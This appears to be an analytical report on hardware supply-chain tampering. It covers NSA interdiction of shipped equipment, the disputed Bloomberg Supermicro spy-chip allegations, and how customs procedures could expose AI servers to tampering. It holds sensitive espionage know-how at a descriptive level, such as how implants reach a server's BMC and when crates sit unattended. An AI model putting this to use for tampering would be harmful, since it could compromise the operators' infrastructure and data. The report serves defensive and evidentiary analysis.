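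None of the six tools was for a router or a firewall, a device that filters the traffic entering and leaving a network. The catalogue has separate implants for Cisco and Juniper firewalls, Juniper routers, and Huawei firewalls and routers, but their sheets do not mention interdiction. The NSA had "widely deployed" JETPLOW, its implant for Cisco firewalls, and could install it remotely on a firewall that already had another NSA implant. Operators were supposed to send the implant for Huawei routers over the internet. One of the Juniper implants could "beacon home", but nothing connects it with Syria.

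Some other products would have required physical access, although their sheets do not specify when or where someone would get it. One was FIREWALK, which fitted inside a network socket, copied the traffic and sent it out by radio, so it could get data out of a network with no internet connection. In August 2008 it was still a prototype, and 50 units cost $537,000, or nearly $11,000 each.

The catalogue is better evidence of the NSA's capabilities than of its operations. The sheets mark five of the six interdiction tools as released and deployed, and IRONCHEF only as ready for delivery. They do not record how many machines received a tool or by which route.

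In 2015 Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, announced that it had found malicious hard-drive firmware from a hacking operation called the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the NSA. The catalogue's IRATEMONK was also hard-drive firmware, so the discovery makes the catalogue's claims more credible, but it does not show that any of the infected drives had been intercepted in transit. In early 2019 Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, told The Intercept that Kaspersky's discovery was the only public case of compromised firmware in real use. Hudson thought either that the industry was bad at finding such attacks or that spies kept them for very specific targets.

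TAO also considered targeting the kind of server that cloud companies use. In 2007, its Persistence Division, which made the implants, kept a list of possible projects for interns. One was an implant for the hypervisor, the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share a physical server. The list contained only ideas, and the 2008 catalogue has no such product.

The manufacturers may not have known about the tampering. Der Spiegel's *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* reported no sign in the documents that the companies had helped the NSA or knew about the tools. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they had no knowledge of such modifications, and Cisco denied putting backdoors in its products for any government. Dell said it complied with the law.

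### An order from a Chinese manufacturer

The NSA tampered with foreign equipment as well as American equipment. The Intercept found a later operation described on a slide from a 2013 "program management review". The target, which the article does not name, was building a network for classified phone calls over the internet and had ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China. The NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and put beacons in the equipment.

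According to the slide, analysts had worked out "with high granularity" how the target bought hardware. This is the clearest evidence of how the agency prepared for an interdiction. The agency studied the customer's purchasing closely enough to find the right shipment, and it expected to use that knowledge again. The slide describes the NSA and its partners as "positioned for success with future opportunities".

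The slide does not report that any of the beacons called back, so the evidence that the operation worked is weaker than in the Syrian case. A network for classified calls may also have been separate from the public internet, which would have made it harder for a beacon to reach its operators.

The operation matters mostly because the buyer had ordered the goods from China and the NSA still intercepted them. Avoiding American suppliers, which might have seemed like the solution to foreign buyers after the 2014 photographs, did not protect this one.

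### "Home field advantage"

The NSA probably needed people nearby to intercept equipment overseas. It had some staff at American embassies through the Special Collection Service, which The Intercept (2019) describes as a covert joint effort with the CIA to collect signals intelligence from diplomatic buildings.

A top-secret presentation from 2011 refers to 80 of the service's sites around the world as "points of presence" that provided a "home field advantage" in the adversary's space. The target country would normally have that advantage, because it controls the roads, warehouses and customs offices. But embassy staff live and work in the country, so they are closer to its equipment and people than their colleagues in the United States.

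The presentation also mentions "human enabled SIGINT", signals intelligence that depends on help from people on the ground, and "opportunities" in the supply chain. The Intercept takes this to suggest that the NSA and CIA tampered with equipment from embassies and consulates around the world. That is a reasonable reading, but the presentation does not describe a case. The figure of 80 is the number of sites, and there is no way to tell how many ever handled an intercepted shipment.

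The evidence is firmer for another NSA program, Target Exploitation (TAREX), which used field agents. A 2012 classification guide, which The Intercept published in 2014, lists "supply chain-enabling" and "hardware implant-enabling" among TAREX's operations. The guide places TAREX staff in Beijing, South Korea, Germany and US embassies. They took part in operations by the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

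China, South Korea and Germany all have large manufacturers of telecommunications equipment, which would make them useful places to intercept it. But the guide does not describe what the staff in those countries did, and no document connects them with the 2013 operation. South Korea and Germany are American allies, so shipping equipment through a friendly country may not protect it from US intelligence.

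### French and German operations

US intelligence also kept notes on its allies' supply-chain operations. They appear in *Air-Gapped Network Threats* (2019), a page from Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki. The Intercept published the page in January 2019, but the copy dates from 2012. An air-gapped network is physically separate from other networks, such as the internet.

By October 2005 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had set up a few front companies to get into the supply chain for computer components. This information came from an official exchange between intelligence services, which is a fairly good source. The Intercept lists Germany under "successful" supply-chain attacks, but the wiki identifies no target and does not report that the BND altered any components.

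Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German author who studies the BND, told The Intercept that the service has used front companies since the 1950s. An employee typically founds a small company that handles only one operation. The BND did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

In the French case, the intelligence service supplied the equipment itself. From 2002 the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, delivered computers and fax equipment to the security services of Senegal, a former French colony. By 2004 it could access all the information the equipment processed. This account came from a "cooperative source with indirect access", so the informant probably heard about the operation secondhand. The DGSE declined to comment, and Senegalese officials did not respond.

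Neither case was an interdiction, because France delivered the machines itself, much as Mossad later sold pagers to Hezbollah. Germany's front companies would have put it in a similar position.

The Intellipedia page mentions two other incidents, both involving Iraq. In 2000 the Iraqi government executed or jailed several people over compromised computers intended for its own use, and blamed Israeli intelligence. The page does not explain when or how the computers were altered, so it is unclear whether this was an interdiction.

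The other incident is an American attempt to disrupt Iraq's military network during the 1991 Gulf War by putting implants in printers. The story closely resembles an April Fool's joke that the computer magazine InfoWorld printed that year. The wiki's editors may have accepted a hoax, so there is good reason to be cautious about its shorter entries.

### Cisco's protest and the NSA's reply

Cisco responded quickly to the photographs, which appeared on 13 May 2014. In a post on behalf of Cisco's leadership, Chandler wrote that the company obeyed American laws restricting exports to certain customers and destinations, and that in return it should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. He warned that without clear rules, customers would look for products they believed were beyond the government's reach.

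Two days later Chambers wrote to President Obama. He argued that the United States had benefited economically from confidence in an open, global internet and that the allegations had damaged that confidence, according to *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014). "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote. The following week Chambers called for "rules of the road" under which countries would agree not to tamper with the supply chain.

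Cisco had a commercial reason to protest. Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reported that some customers in developing economies had delayed purchases because of the NSA scandal. Cisco had told investors this within days of the photographs' release, so earlier disclosures were probably the main cause of the delays.

Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first issued on 16 May, concluded that the leaked article contained no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques and revealed no new vulnerabilities. Cisco could therefore give only general advice to customers who wanted to know whether their routers were safe. Its suggestions included securing network devices and watching for unexpected traffic or logins. The company later began sending some equipment to decoy addresses.

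When The Intercept asked about TAREX and related programs in October 2014, the NSA replied that it "should come as no surprise" that it carries out targeted operations against agile adversaries. It also cited a presidential directive that it said requires intelligence policies to take global trade and an open internet into account. In its reply, the agency neither confirmed nor denied that it had altered equipment in transit, and it did not promise to stop.

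More details came out after that statement, including the Syrian buyer's name in 2015 and the Chinese order in 2019. The documents behind The Intercept's 2019 article date from 2007 to 2013, so they cannot show whether TAO, since renamed Computer Network Operations, still intercepts shipments.

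## Did China put spy chips in Supermicro servers?

Nobody has publicly shown that China did. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that agents working for China's military had hidden tiny chips on the motherboards of servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. Supermicro and the customers named in the story denied the report in unusual detail. As of late 2026, nobody is known to have shown an altered board in public.

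Bloomberg alleged tampering at factories in China, not in transit, so the case would not be interdiction even if every detail were true. It is still relevant because a chip that could spy on a data center when added at a factory could do the same when added in a warehouse, and the buyer might be unable to tell where it was added. Two related stories, one from a source Bloomberg named and one about Apple, do concern tampering during shipping.

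### A chip the size of a grain of rice

Much of the story, *The Big Hack* by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, was about Elemental, a video technology company that Amazon bought in 2015. According to passages that the technology blogger John Gruber quoted, testers found that the motherboards of Elemental's servers had a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not part of the original design. US Defense Department data centers, CIA drone operations and Navy warships used Elemental's servers.

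Bloomberg reported that Apple found malicious chips too, in the summer of 2015. At the time, Apple was planning to order more than 30,000 Supermicro servers over two years. The operation reportedly reached about 30 American companies. The chip supposedly worked through the BMC, the server's remote-management computer, and made the server contact outside computers for further instructions.

Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources. Six were current or former senior national security officials, three were senior insiders at Apple and two worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four of the six officials told Bloomberg that Apple was a victim. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*, an analysis by a server-review website, also counted six former Supermicro employees. Bloomberg cited them on the languages spoken at the company's offices but did not report that any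 had seen tampering.

It is not clear how many of the 17 sources had seen a chip. Bloomberg said they "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks", a description that could include someone who confirmed only that an investigation existed.

### The telecom company and the switched boxes

Five days later Bloomberg reported a different implant. Yossi Appleboum, co-chief executive of the security company Sepio Systems, said he had found it that August in a Supermicro server at a large American telecommunications company, which he could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. The implant was in the Ethernet connector, the socket for a network cable, according to Axios' *Bloomberg* (2018). Fox Business' *Hacked Supermicro system at US telecom firm* adds that experts inspected the server after noticing unusual communications from it, and that the telecommunications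 company then removed the server from its network.

This time Bloomberg named its source, but Appleboum objected to how it had used the finding. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he said he had seen similar tampering in equipment from several makers, including network switches from major American brands, and called Supermicro innocent.

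Appleboum's "educated guess" was that most tampering happens after manufacture, because it is easier then and the culprit is harder to trace. Investigators can go back and ask questions at a factory, but many people handle a shipment. Appleboum also described an investigation outside the United States in which someone had taken money to switch boxes during shipment.

That story comes closer to interdiction than anything Bloomberg published, but Appleboum gave no date, country or product. Appleboum's company sells protection against hardware attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them. ServeTheHome later wrote that Appleboum had told Bloomberg the tampering probably took place on the way to the data center. The published interview is less specific, and in it Appleboum counts technicians and others who work inside a customer's building as part of the supply chain.

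### The 2021 sequel

In February 2021, Robertson and Riley published a follow-up, *The Long Hack*, which described the 2018 story as part of a longer chain of events. They cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials who said that Supermicro's products had been under federal scrutiny for years. According to five of the officials, the FBI opened a counterintelligence investigation in about 2012 and monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. It used warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a secret court approve surveillance in national security cases.

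Bloomberg's article combined quite different kinds of incidents. It attributed the earliest, at the Pentagon, to malicious code in the chips that start the machine, and a 2014 incident at Intel to malware that a server had downloaded from a supplier's update site, neither of which required an extra part. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, instead attributed the Pentagon incident to "secret chips" that sent network data to China, and called the Intel incident similar.

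| Alleged incident | Reported victim | Reported form of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | US Defense Department | Code hidden in start-up firmware |
| 2014 | Intel | Malware from an update site |
| 2015 | Elemental, owned by Amazon from that year | Chip added to the motherboard |
| 2015 | Apple | Chip added to the motherboard |
| 2018 | Unnamed US telecom company | Implant in a network socket |

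Several people now spoke about added chips under their own names. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, described a briefing by US Air Force officials who wanted to keep Supermicro equipment out of a contract. Schneier quotes Quinn's account at length in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*. Quinn said the chip was "architected onto the final device" rather than soldered on afterwards, in a way that would let the board pass quality tests. Mukul Kumar, former head of security at the chip designer Altera, recalled a briefing about a chip that should not have been on the board. Mike Janke, an investor in security companies, said he knew of similar FBI briefings.

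Jay Tabb, who had led the FBI's national security branch, told Bloomberg that Supermicro illustrated how exposed American companies are when they manufacture in China. He would not discuss the details of any investigation, but his on-the-record statement is probably the best support Bloomberg has for the claim that the FBI took the matter seriously.

However, none of these people said they had examined an altered board. Quinn was repeating what Air Force officials had said, and those officials may have been repeating someone else. In *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021), the security specialist Matt Tait objects that the story was too big, and the denials too blunt, to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Hackett also points out that Bloomberg did not try to strengthen its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the companies only to note that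 they had called for a retraction.

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the original story was plausible but untrue. After the sequel, he wrote in a 2021 post, "I seem to have been wrong", and added in a comment that the Defense Department believed the threat was real and was funding research into it. But the department could have believed in the general threat without having found a chip in a Supermicro server. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, replied under the same post that Bloomberg's reporting was too poor to trust until another news organization confirmed it.

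### What Apple, Amazon and Supermicro said

On the day the first story appeared, Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also said that Topsy, a search company it owned, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, and that its voice assistant Siri had never run on servers Supermicro sold to Apple. Apple added that it was under no gag order.

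Four days later George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for information security, signed a letter to the chairs and senior members of two congressional committees. Apple (2018) wrote in the letter that Bloomberg had offered only "vague secondhand accounts" of the chips, and that some claims in the story came from a single anonymous source. Apple added that its security tools constantly scanned for the kind of outgoing connection the story described and had found none.

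Amazon's denial was just as specific. Steve Schmidt, AWS's chief information security officer, confirmed in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had hired an outside company to assess Elemental's security before buying it. That company recommended some improvements but found no problem with modified hardware. Bloomberg had also reported that Amazon later found malicious chips in a Beijing data center and sold the data center's equipment to get rid of it. Schmidt denied that Amazon had found any such chips and said Chinese regulations had required the sale.

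Apple's and Amazon's statements that they never found spy chips are much stronger evidence than such denials usually are, because Bloomberg had reported that both companies found the chips and told the government about them. Usually, a company that finds nothing may simply have missed an implant designed to go unnoticed. Gruber concluded that either the story was significantly wrong about Apple and Amazon or their denials were blatantly false. Deliberate lying is less likely because a false statement to Congress or investors would have put the companies at legal risk.

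MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said Apple had "turned the company upside down" looking for evidence. An engineer who worked on the search told BuzzFeed News, in remarks Gizmodo repeated, that Bloomberg had given Apple nothing to examine: "No hardware. No chips. No emails." A small group inside Apple could in theory have kept a discovery from everyone else.

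Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip, that no customer had reported one and that no government agency had contacted it about the allegations. The lack of contact doesn't rule out an FBI investigation, since agents secretly monitoring some of the company's workers would have had good reason not to tell the company.

China also denied the allegations, calling them "attempts to discredit China and Chinese enterprises", according to *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a legal database from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research center. The entry also records that at least some US agencies kept buying Supermicro's products, reportedly for unclassified work. This suggests the agencies did not believe its boards were generally unsafe, but it would be consistent with tampering in a few targeted cases.

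### The outside audit

Supermicro hired an investigations firm in October 2018. In a December letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) said the firm had tested a representative sample of motherboards and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The sample included the type of board Bloomberg had pictured, boards bought by companies named in the story, and newer boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello & Co, citing a person familiar with the work. The firm had also examined software and design files, and found no unauthorized parts or signals being sent out.

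The audit is evidence against a change to the standard design, which would appear in every board of that type. It is weaker evidence against tampering with a small number of targeted boards. Supermicro's letter did not give the sample size. If one board in a hundred carried an extra chip, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Menn's source also spoke of "versions" sold to Apple and Amazon, so the testing firm may have examined boards of the same model rather than the ones the two companies had used.

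Supermicro paid for the audit and announced the result itself, although customers could ask for more detail. Its letter also said that it kept employees at its contractors' plants, tested every layer of every board and gave no single employee or contractor unrestricted access to the complete design. These measures would make it harder to add a chip during manufacturing, but they don't protect a finished server on its way to a customer.

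### What the American and British authorities said

The day after the first story, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple", according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said much the same a day later. Neither agency claimed to have inspected any servers, and the British one asked anyone with credible intelligence to get in touch.

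When Senator Charles Grassley later asked DHS whether it stood by its denial, the department went further, replying in writing that it did not have "any evidence to support the claims". Still, DHS is separate from the FBI, and very few people outside the bureau might have known about a counterintelligence investigation.

Rob Joyce's reaction is harder to dismiss because, as the NSA's senior adviser on cybersecurity, he had broad access to intelligence. He told an audience at the US Chamber of Commerce that the agency was "befuddled" and could find no ties to the claims in the article, as AppleInsider reported, and asked people who knew something to come forward. Fortune (2018) also quoted him as worrying that "we're chasing shadows right now". In 2021 the NSA told Bloomberg that it stood by its 2018 comments. It also said it could not confirm that an incident described in the new article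 had ever occurred, according to a statement from Supermicro (2021).

An agency that wanted to protect its sources could have declined to comment, as the FBI did before the first story came out. It might instead have denied knowledge of a real operation, but it would have had little reason to publicly ask for information.

### Bloomberg's defense

Bloomberg has never retracted either story. In 2018 it said that it had spent more than a year reporting and conducted over 100 interviews, and that its 17 sources included government officials and insiders at the companies. It also said it had printed the full statements of three companies and of China's foreign ministry. "We stand by our story and are confident in our reporting and sources," it told Fortune (2018) and others.

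The number of sources would be persuasive if each had learned about the chips independently. If several had attended the same briefing, or heard about it from colleagues, their agreement would show only that the briefing took place. Readers can't check whether the sources were independent, because Bloomberg could not explain how each one knew without putting some of them at risk.

### Could such a chip work?

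Several specialists thought such an attack could work, including some who doubted the story. The Intercept quotes Weaver, who dismissed the report, as calling it disturbing because the attack "would have worked". A server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which has far-reaching access to the server, loads some of its data from a memory chip on the board. Weaver explained that a rogue chip would need only two connections to replace part of that data in transit and take over the BMC. Markettos, a hardware researcher at Cambridge, concluded in *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* that the story seemed to "pass the sniff test".

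In December 2018 Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, demonstrated the idea on a Supermicro board at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Hudson's prototype changed the BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from the flash chip, so that the BMC ran Hudson's code. Hudson did not claim to know whether Bloomberg was right.

Hudson altered a finished board, as an interdictor would have to. His demonstration is therefore better evidence that such interdiction is possible than that the factory operation Bloomberg reported happened. That operation would also have required someone to add the part on a production line and get it past repeated tests without any worker or inspector reporting it.

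Mehta and colleagues used the allegation as a case study in *The Big Hack Explained* (2020). They considered it from both an attacker's and an investigator's point of view, described weak points in the circuit board supply chain, and called for better visual inspection. They worked from the published story and had none of the alleged boards, so their paper, too, can only help show whether the attack was possible.

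Network traffic is a more serious problem for Bloomberg's account. A spy chip is of little use unless its operators can reach it, and large companies normally keep BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet. Joe Grand, a hardware specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted, said that somebody should have seen the traffic. Hudson thought there were ways to communicate with a BMC without producing easily recognized traffic, and Markettos was unsure that blocking its connections would be enough. Perhaps an implant's traffic could have gone unnoticed at one careful company, but that is harder to believe of 30, especially when Bloomberg reported that some of them had found the implant.

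It is also unclear why China would choose this method. Fortune suggested that spies could have tampered with Supermicro's "notoriously buggy firmware" instead, which would be simpler and leave no extra part to find. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that an attack during design or manufacture was plausible but highly risky for the attacker, and that less risky methods would achieve the same result. These arguments make the story less likely but don't disprove it, since the KGB built an elaborate replacement part for a typewriter when simpler bugs existed.

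### Where are the boards?

Nobody has published a photograph of an altered board from the alleged operation. Bloomberg illustrated its first story, but Charles Liang, Supermicro's chief executive, complained that Bloomberg had "not produced a single affected motherboard". OVH, a large French web host that uses many Supermicro boards, checked its equipment and reported no tampering. By 2021 Hackett was asking why no spy chip had turned up in public, which remains unexplained.

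This would be surprising if the operation had been as large as Bloomberg described. Data centers replace servers every few years and resell or scrap many of the old ones. After October 2018, any researcher who found a strange part on an old Supermicro board would have had a strong reason to publish it. Schneier's first objection in 2018 was that if chips had been planted "en masse", a photograph of one would already have surfaced.

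A small operation might leave no such trail. If only a few boards were altered, the FBI or another agency could have collected them all and classified what it learned. However, news of the bugged typewriters in Moscow leaked within a year and the NSA eventually published a detailed history, whereas nothing comparable exists for Supermicro.

### Did the sources confuse different events?

The denials and the anonymous accounts could both be honest, because some of Bloomberg's sources may have described real incidents that did not involve added chips. Apple's "best guess" was that they had confused the story with an infected driver (software that operates a device) found on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs in 2016. Apple had judged the infection accidental. The news site The Information reported in 2017 that Apple had dropped Supermicro after finding a security problem in a server.

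This could explain part of the story, but the dates do not match, because Bloomberg placed Apple's discovery in the summer of 2015. An infection at Apple also could not account for the claims about Amazon. In Amazon's case, both sides agree that an outside company reviewed Elemental's security in 2015 and found something to fix. A source who had not read the review but knew it had found weaknesses might have connected it with warnings about chips. That is speculation, and it doesn't fit Bloomberg's statement that two people inside AWS had described the attack in detail.

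A broader explanation is that the story may have begun with malicious firmware. Firmware is stored in chips, so "a chip with malicious code in it" could easily have become "a malicious chip" as the story passed from engineers to managers to reporters, as one reader of Schneier's blog suggested. The Pentagon incident in Bloomberg's sequel involved malicious firmware.

US intelligence was worried about such firmware at the time. The Intercept found that a 2012 Intellipedia page appeared to describe malicious start-up firmware from China's People's Liberation Army. The page also listed versions from two widely used suppliers as "compromised", although this may only have meant that they had known weaknesses. A 2009 national intelligence estimate judged that China was "probably" conducting supply chain operations, but noted considerable uncertainty because victims rarely reported incidents and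 the technology to detect tampering was lacking. None of these documents mentions the chips Bloomberg described.

Firmware cannot explain everything in the sequel, because Quinn and Kumar both recalled warnings about an added part, and Quinn described it physically. If their memories are accurate, some officials believed that such a chip existed. The officials may have seen one, or they may have been passing on unconfirmed intelligence. Agencies sometimes warn companies before they are certain, since waiting for proof could let an attack succeed.

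Bloomberg's reporting may also have confused hypothetical attacks with real ones. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted in the story, told the podcast Risky Business that its technical details closely resembled hypothetical examples FitzPatrick had given the reporter. FitzPatrick found it strange that sources had then confirmed all of them. An official who has heard only a vague warning might agree that a reporter's description of a possible attack sounds right without independently knowing whether it happened.

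The evidence suggests that US officials suspected tampering with Supermicro equipment and warned some companies about it. The claims about Apple and Amazon are probably wrong. Somebody may have altered a small number of boards for other targets, but no public evidence establishes this.

### Apple's reported fears about shipping

In March 2016, two years before Bloomberg's story, The Information reported that Apple suspected unknown parties of intercepting its servers during shipping and adding chips and firmware to them. Apple had at one point assigned staff to photograph motherboards and write down what each chip was for. The concern was reportedly one of its reasons for designing its own servers.

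The claim came from one unnamed person and described a suspicion, with no altered server to support it. It is compatible with Apple's later denials, because a company can fear tampering, look for it and find nothing. The photographs make those denials somewhat more credible, since staff who had gone through a board chip by chip would have been more likely than most customers to notice an extra one, though they could still have missed a part hidden inside another component.

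The Information's report appeared less than two years after Greenwald published the photographs of NSA staff opening Cisco boxes. Apple may simply have been reacting to proof that the US government tampered with shipments. A rumor about Apple's precautions could also have contributed to the later story about Chinese chips, but nothing published connects the two.

### What would settle the dispute

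An altered board would be the best evidence if several independent laboratories could examine it. They would need a reference board of the same model and revision for comparison. They would also need a record of who had held the suspect board since it was made, because someone could solder a chip onto an old motherboard and present it as proof. Finally, they would have to show what the chip did, since manufacturers sometimes change components for ordinary reasons.

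How the chip was attached could help show where the tampering took place. A part buried between the layers of the board, as Quinn described, would point to the factory, because nobody can easily insert one into a finished board. A part on the surface could have been added at the factory, in transit or in the data center. To link the chip to China, investigators would need more evidence, such as the addresses it contacted or a confession from someone at the plant.

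Government records could resolve much of the question even if no altered board is ever produced. The FBI could release the material behind its briefings, or say whether it ever had an altered board. The warrant applications that Bloomberg described would show what agents suspected and why, though even a genuine warrant against a Supermicro employee would not prove that a chip existed. Public testimony from a former official who had personally examined an altered board would be more useful than more secondhand accounts.

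Proving that no chip ever existed is much harder. Nardello's full report, with the number of boards examined, their serial numbers and the methods used, would let outsiders judge how large an operation the audit could have missed. Amazon could also publish the 2015 assessment of Elemental, which Bloomberg admitted it had never seen. That would test the claim about Elemental directly, but it could not clear every Supermicro board ever made.

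## How exposed are AI servers when they pass through customs?

Customs officers can hold an AI server, open its crate and take parts away for analysis. Every country on the route has these powers, including the exporting country and any country where the freight changes planes. The importer can normally watch an official examination, but can't continuously watch a crate in storage.

US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and Malaysian customs seized about 100 servers in 2026. These cases show that officials can open the crates and reach the machines. There is no public case of a government using customs to add an implant that could read an AI server's data or control it.

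### The rules on clearance

Clearance is the set of formalities required before goods can enter a country. The main international treaty on clearance is the Revised Kyoto Convention (text in UN Statistics Division, *Revised Kyoto Convention*). Every country that joins must follow its general rules but can choose which of the more specialized annexes to accept, including the one on temporary storage.

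The European Union is replacing its customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), with *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (EUR-Lex, 2026). The reform entered into force in September 2026, with changes to follow gradually, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). In *Council and Parliament agree on EU customs reform*, written before adoption, the law firm King & Spalding expected the new rules to apply in full 12 months after publication, which would be September 2027. Both codes therefore matter for a data center now under construction.

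The United Arab Emirates, which hosts large AI data centers, uses a customs law that the Arab Gulf states share, and Dubai Customs provides the text as the *Common Customs Law*. The table combines these rules to trace a rack of servers through import.

| Step | Who holds the rack | How long it takes | Can the importer attend? | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The carrier | The carrier must deliver it to customs without delay | No specific right | Cargo manifest |
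| Temporary storage | A terminal or warehouse operator, under customs control | Up to 90 days in the EU | Visits, with permission from customs | The operator's stock records |
| Declaration | The same operator | The importer can often file it before arrival | The importer or an agent files it | Declaration and supporting documents |
| Risk selection | The same operator | No fixed time | No | The decision to examine or not |
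| Scan or opening | Customs, often with the importer's own handlers | As soon as possible after the declaration, with no fixed limit | Normally yes | The result of the examination |
| Release | The importer's carrier | Once the papers and duties are in order | Yes | Release decision and receipt for any duty |

### Arrival and storage

The carrier has custody when the plane lands. Under the Kyoto rules, it must take the goods directly to a customs office or another approved place without altering the packaging or interfering with any seals. It also gives customs a manifest, which in the Gulf lists the number of packages, their marks, and the names of the sender and recipient.

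A customs service therefore knows whose rack it is before anyone opens the crate. The NSA had to study one target's purchasing in detail to find the right shipment, but a customs service routinely receives much of that information. It may not know which data center hall the rack will go to or what the developer plans to run on it.

The rack then goes into temporary storage, in approved premises where goods wait under customs control until someone files a declaration. A private company usually runs the store, but customs sets the rules for how it is built and managed and what accounts the operator keeps. *Article 149 End of temporary storage* gives an importer in the EU 90 days to place the goods under a customs procedure or re-export them. Most importers of a rack worth millions of dollars will want it released within days, though a missing permit could delay it much longer.

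A rack can stay even longer in a bonded warehouse. The Kyoto customs rules require countries to let non-perishable goods stay for at least a year. This helps a developer whose building is unfinished, but it also gives an interdictor months to choose when to tamper with the rack.

The importer has only limited access during this time. Under the Gulf law, nobody may enter a customs warehouse or storage yard, or remove the goods, without approval from customs. The owner can ask to check the goods under customs supervision before filing the declaration. The Kyoto rules are similar. They provide for visits, but a developer that wanted its own guard beside the crate around the clock would have to negotiate for one.

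### Declaration and risk selection

The customs declaration describes the goods and what the importer wants to do with them. The person who files it, the declarant, may be the importer or a local agent. Several of the rights in customs law belong to the declarant, even if someone else owns the goods.

The version of the 2013 code on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, normally requires the declarant to be established in the EU. A foreign developer with no European company would therefore have to rely on a local firm to make the declaration. If customs opened a crate, the firm could attend, but the developer might hear about it only afterwards. The developer could avoid this by requiring the firm, in their contract, to notify it, or by naming its own engineer as the firm's representative.

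Filing early can shorten the wait. Countries that follow the Kyoto rules must let importers file before the goods arrive, and the 2013 code allows this up to 30 days ahead. These countries must also offer special procedures to trusted companies with a good compliance record, including clearance at the company's own premises. A rack cleared this way could spend much less time in an airport warehouse, but customs decides which companies are trusted.

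Customs next decides whether to examine the goods. The World Customs Organization guide *Other measures to enhance impartiality, non-discrimination and transparency* quotes the treaty's basic rule that all goods entering or leaving a country are subject to customs control, even if no duty is payable. Customs services must use risk analysis to choose which goods to examine and how thoroughly. The new EU code also allows random checks. Under the Council of the European Union (2026) text, officials must record the risk analysis, the decision and the result in a shared EU database.

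In February 2026 Oman adopted amendments to the shared Gulf customs law that leave officials almost complete discretion in selecting goods. According to Decree.om's *Royal Decree 28/2026 Amending Some Provisions of the Common Customs Law* (2026), officials select goods by risk management "and any other standards that the administration deems appropriate".

The importer has no say in which crates customs inspects and usually can't find out why a particular one was chosen. An intelligence service that wanted to examine a crate could ask customs to flag it as a smuggling risk. The request would be hard to distinguish from an honest one, because AI servers are a real smuggling risk. They are expensive, several countries restrict their movement, and smugglers ship them under false descriptions.

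### Scanning, opening and sampling

Customs releases many shipments without examining them. When it inspects one, it may start with an X-ray scan, which leaves the crate closed. The scan can reveal that a crate of "electric components" is full of servers, but it is a poor test for tampering. Even the NSA's close-up X-rays of typewriters nearly missed the Soviet implants.

Under the Kyoto rules, customs officers examine goods to check that their nature, origin, condition, quantity and value match the declaration. An officer can do that by opening the crate, counting the servers and reading their labels. Officers would rarely have a reason to take the cover off a server, although one looking for restricted chips might want to see which GPUs were inside.

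Rules differ on who may be present when customs examines goods. Under the Kyoto Convention, customs must grant a declarant's request to attend "unless exceptional circumstances exist", which the treaty does not define. The EU's 2013 code gives the declarant a right to be present or represented, and the article itself contains no such exception. The new EU code extends this right to the importer, exporter, carrier and holder of a transit procedure, but lets customs require unpacking "at any time". In guidance on taking samples, the European Commission says officers may go ahead alone if the declarant chooses not to attend.

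The Gulf law offers the strongest protection but makes a large exception to it. Article 54 allows an examination only in the presence of the owner or a representative. Article 55 lets customs open packages without the owner if it suspects prohibited goods and the owner doesn't come at the appointed time. "When necessary", customs may also inspect the goods before notifying the owner. A committee appointed by the head of customs can carry out this inspection, and a report must be written, but the article does not require customs to show it to the owner.

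Oman's amended Article 55 goes slightly further. It keeps the power to inspect before notifying the owner and no longer mentions a suspicion of prohibited goods. Neither version authorizes officials to alter what they find, but both allow them to be alone with an open crate for a time without the owner's knowledge.

In the EU, the importer's side also does much of the physical work. The declarant unpacks and handles the goods, or takes responsibility for this work, and pays for it. This is practical for a rack that weighs more than a ton and is easy to damage. It also means someone working for the importer will probably be next to the rack while officers examine it.

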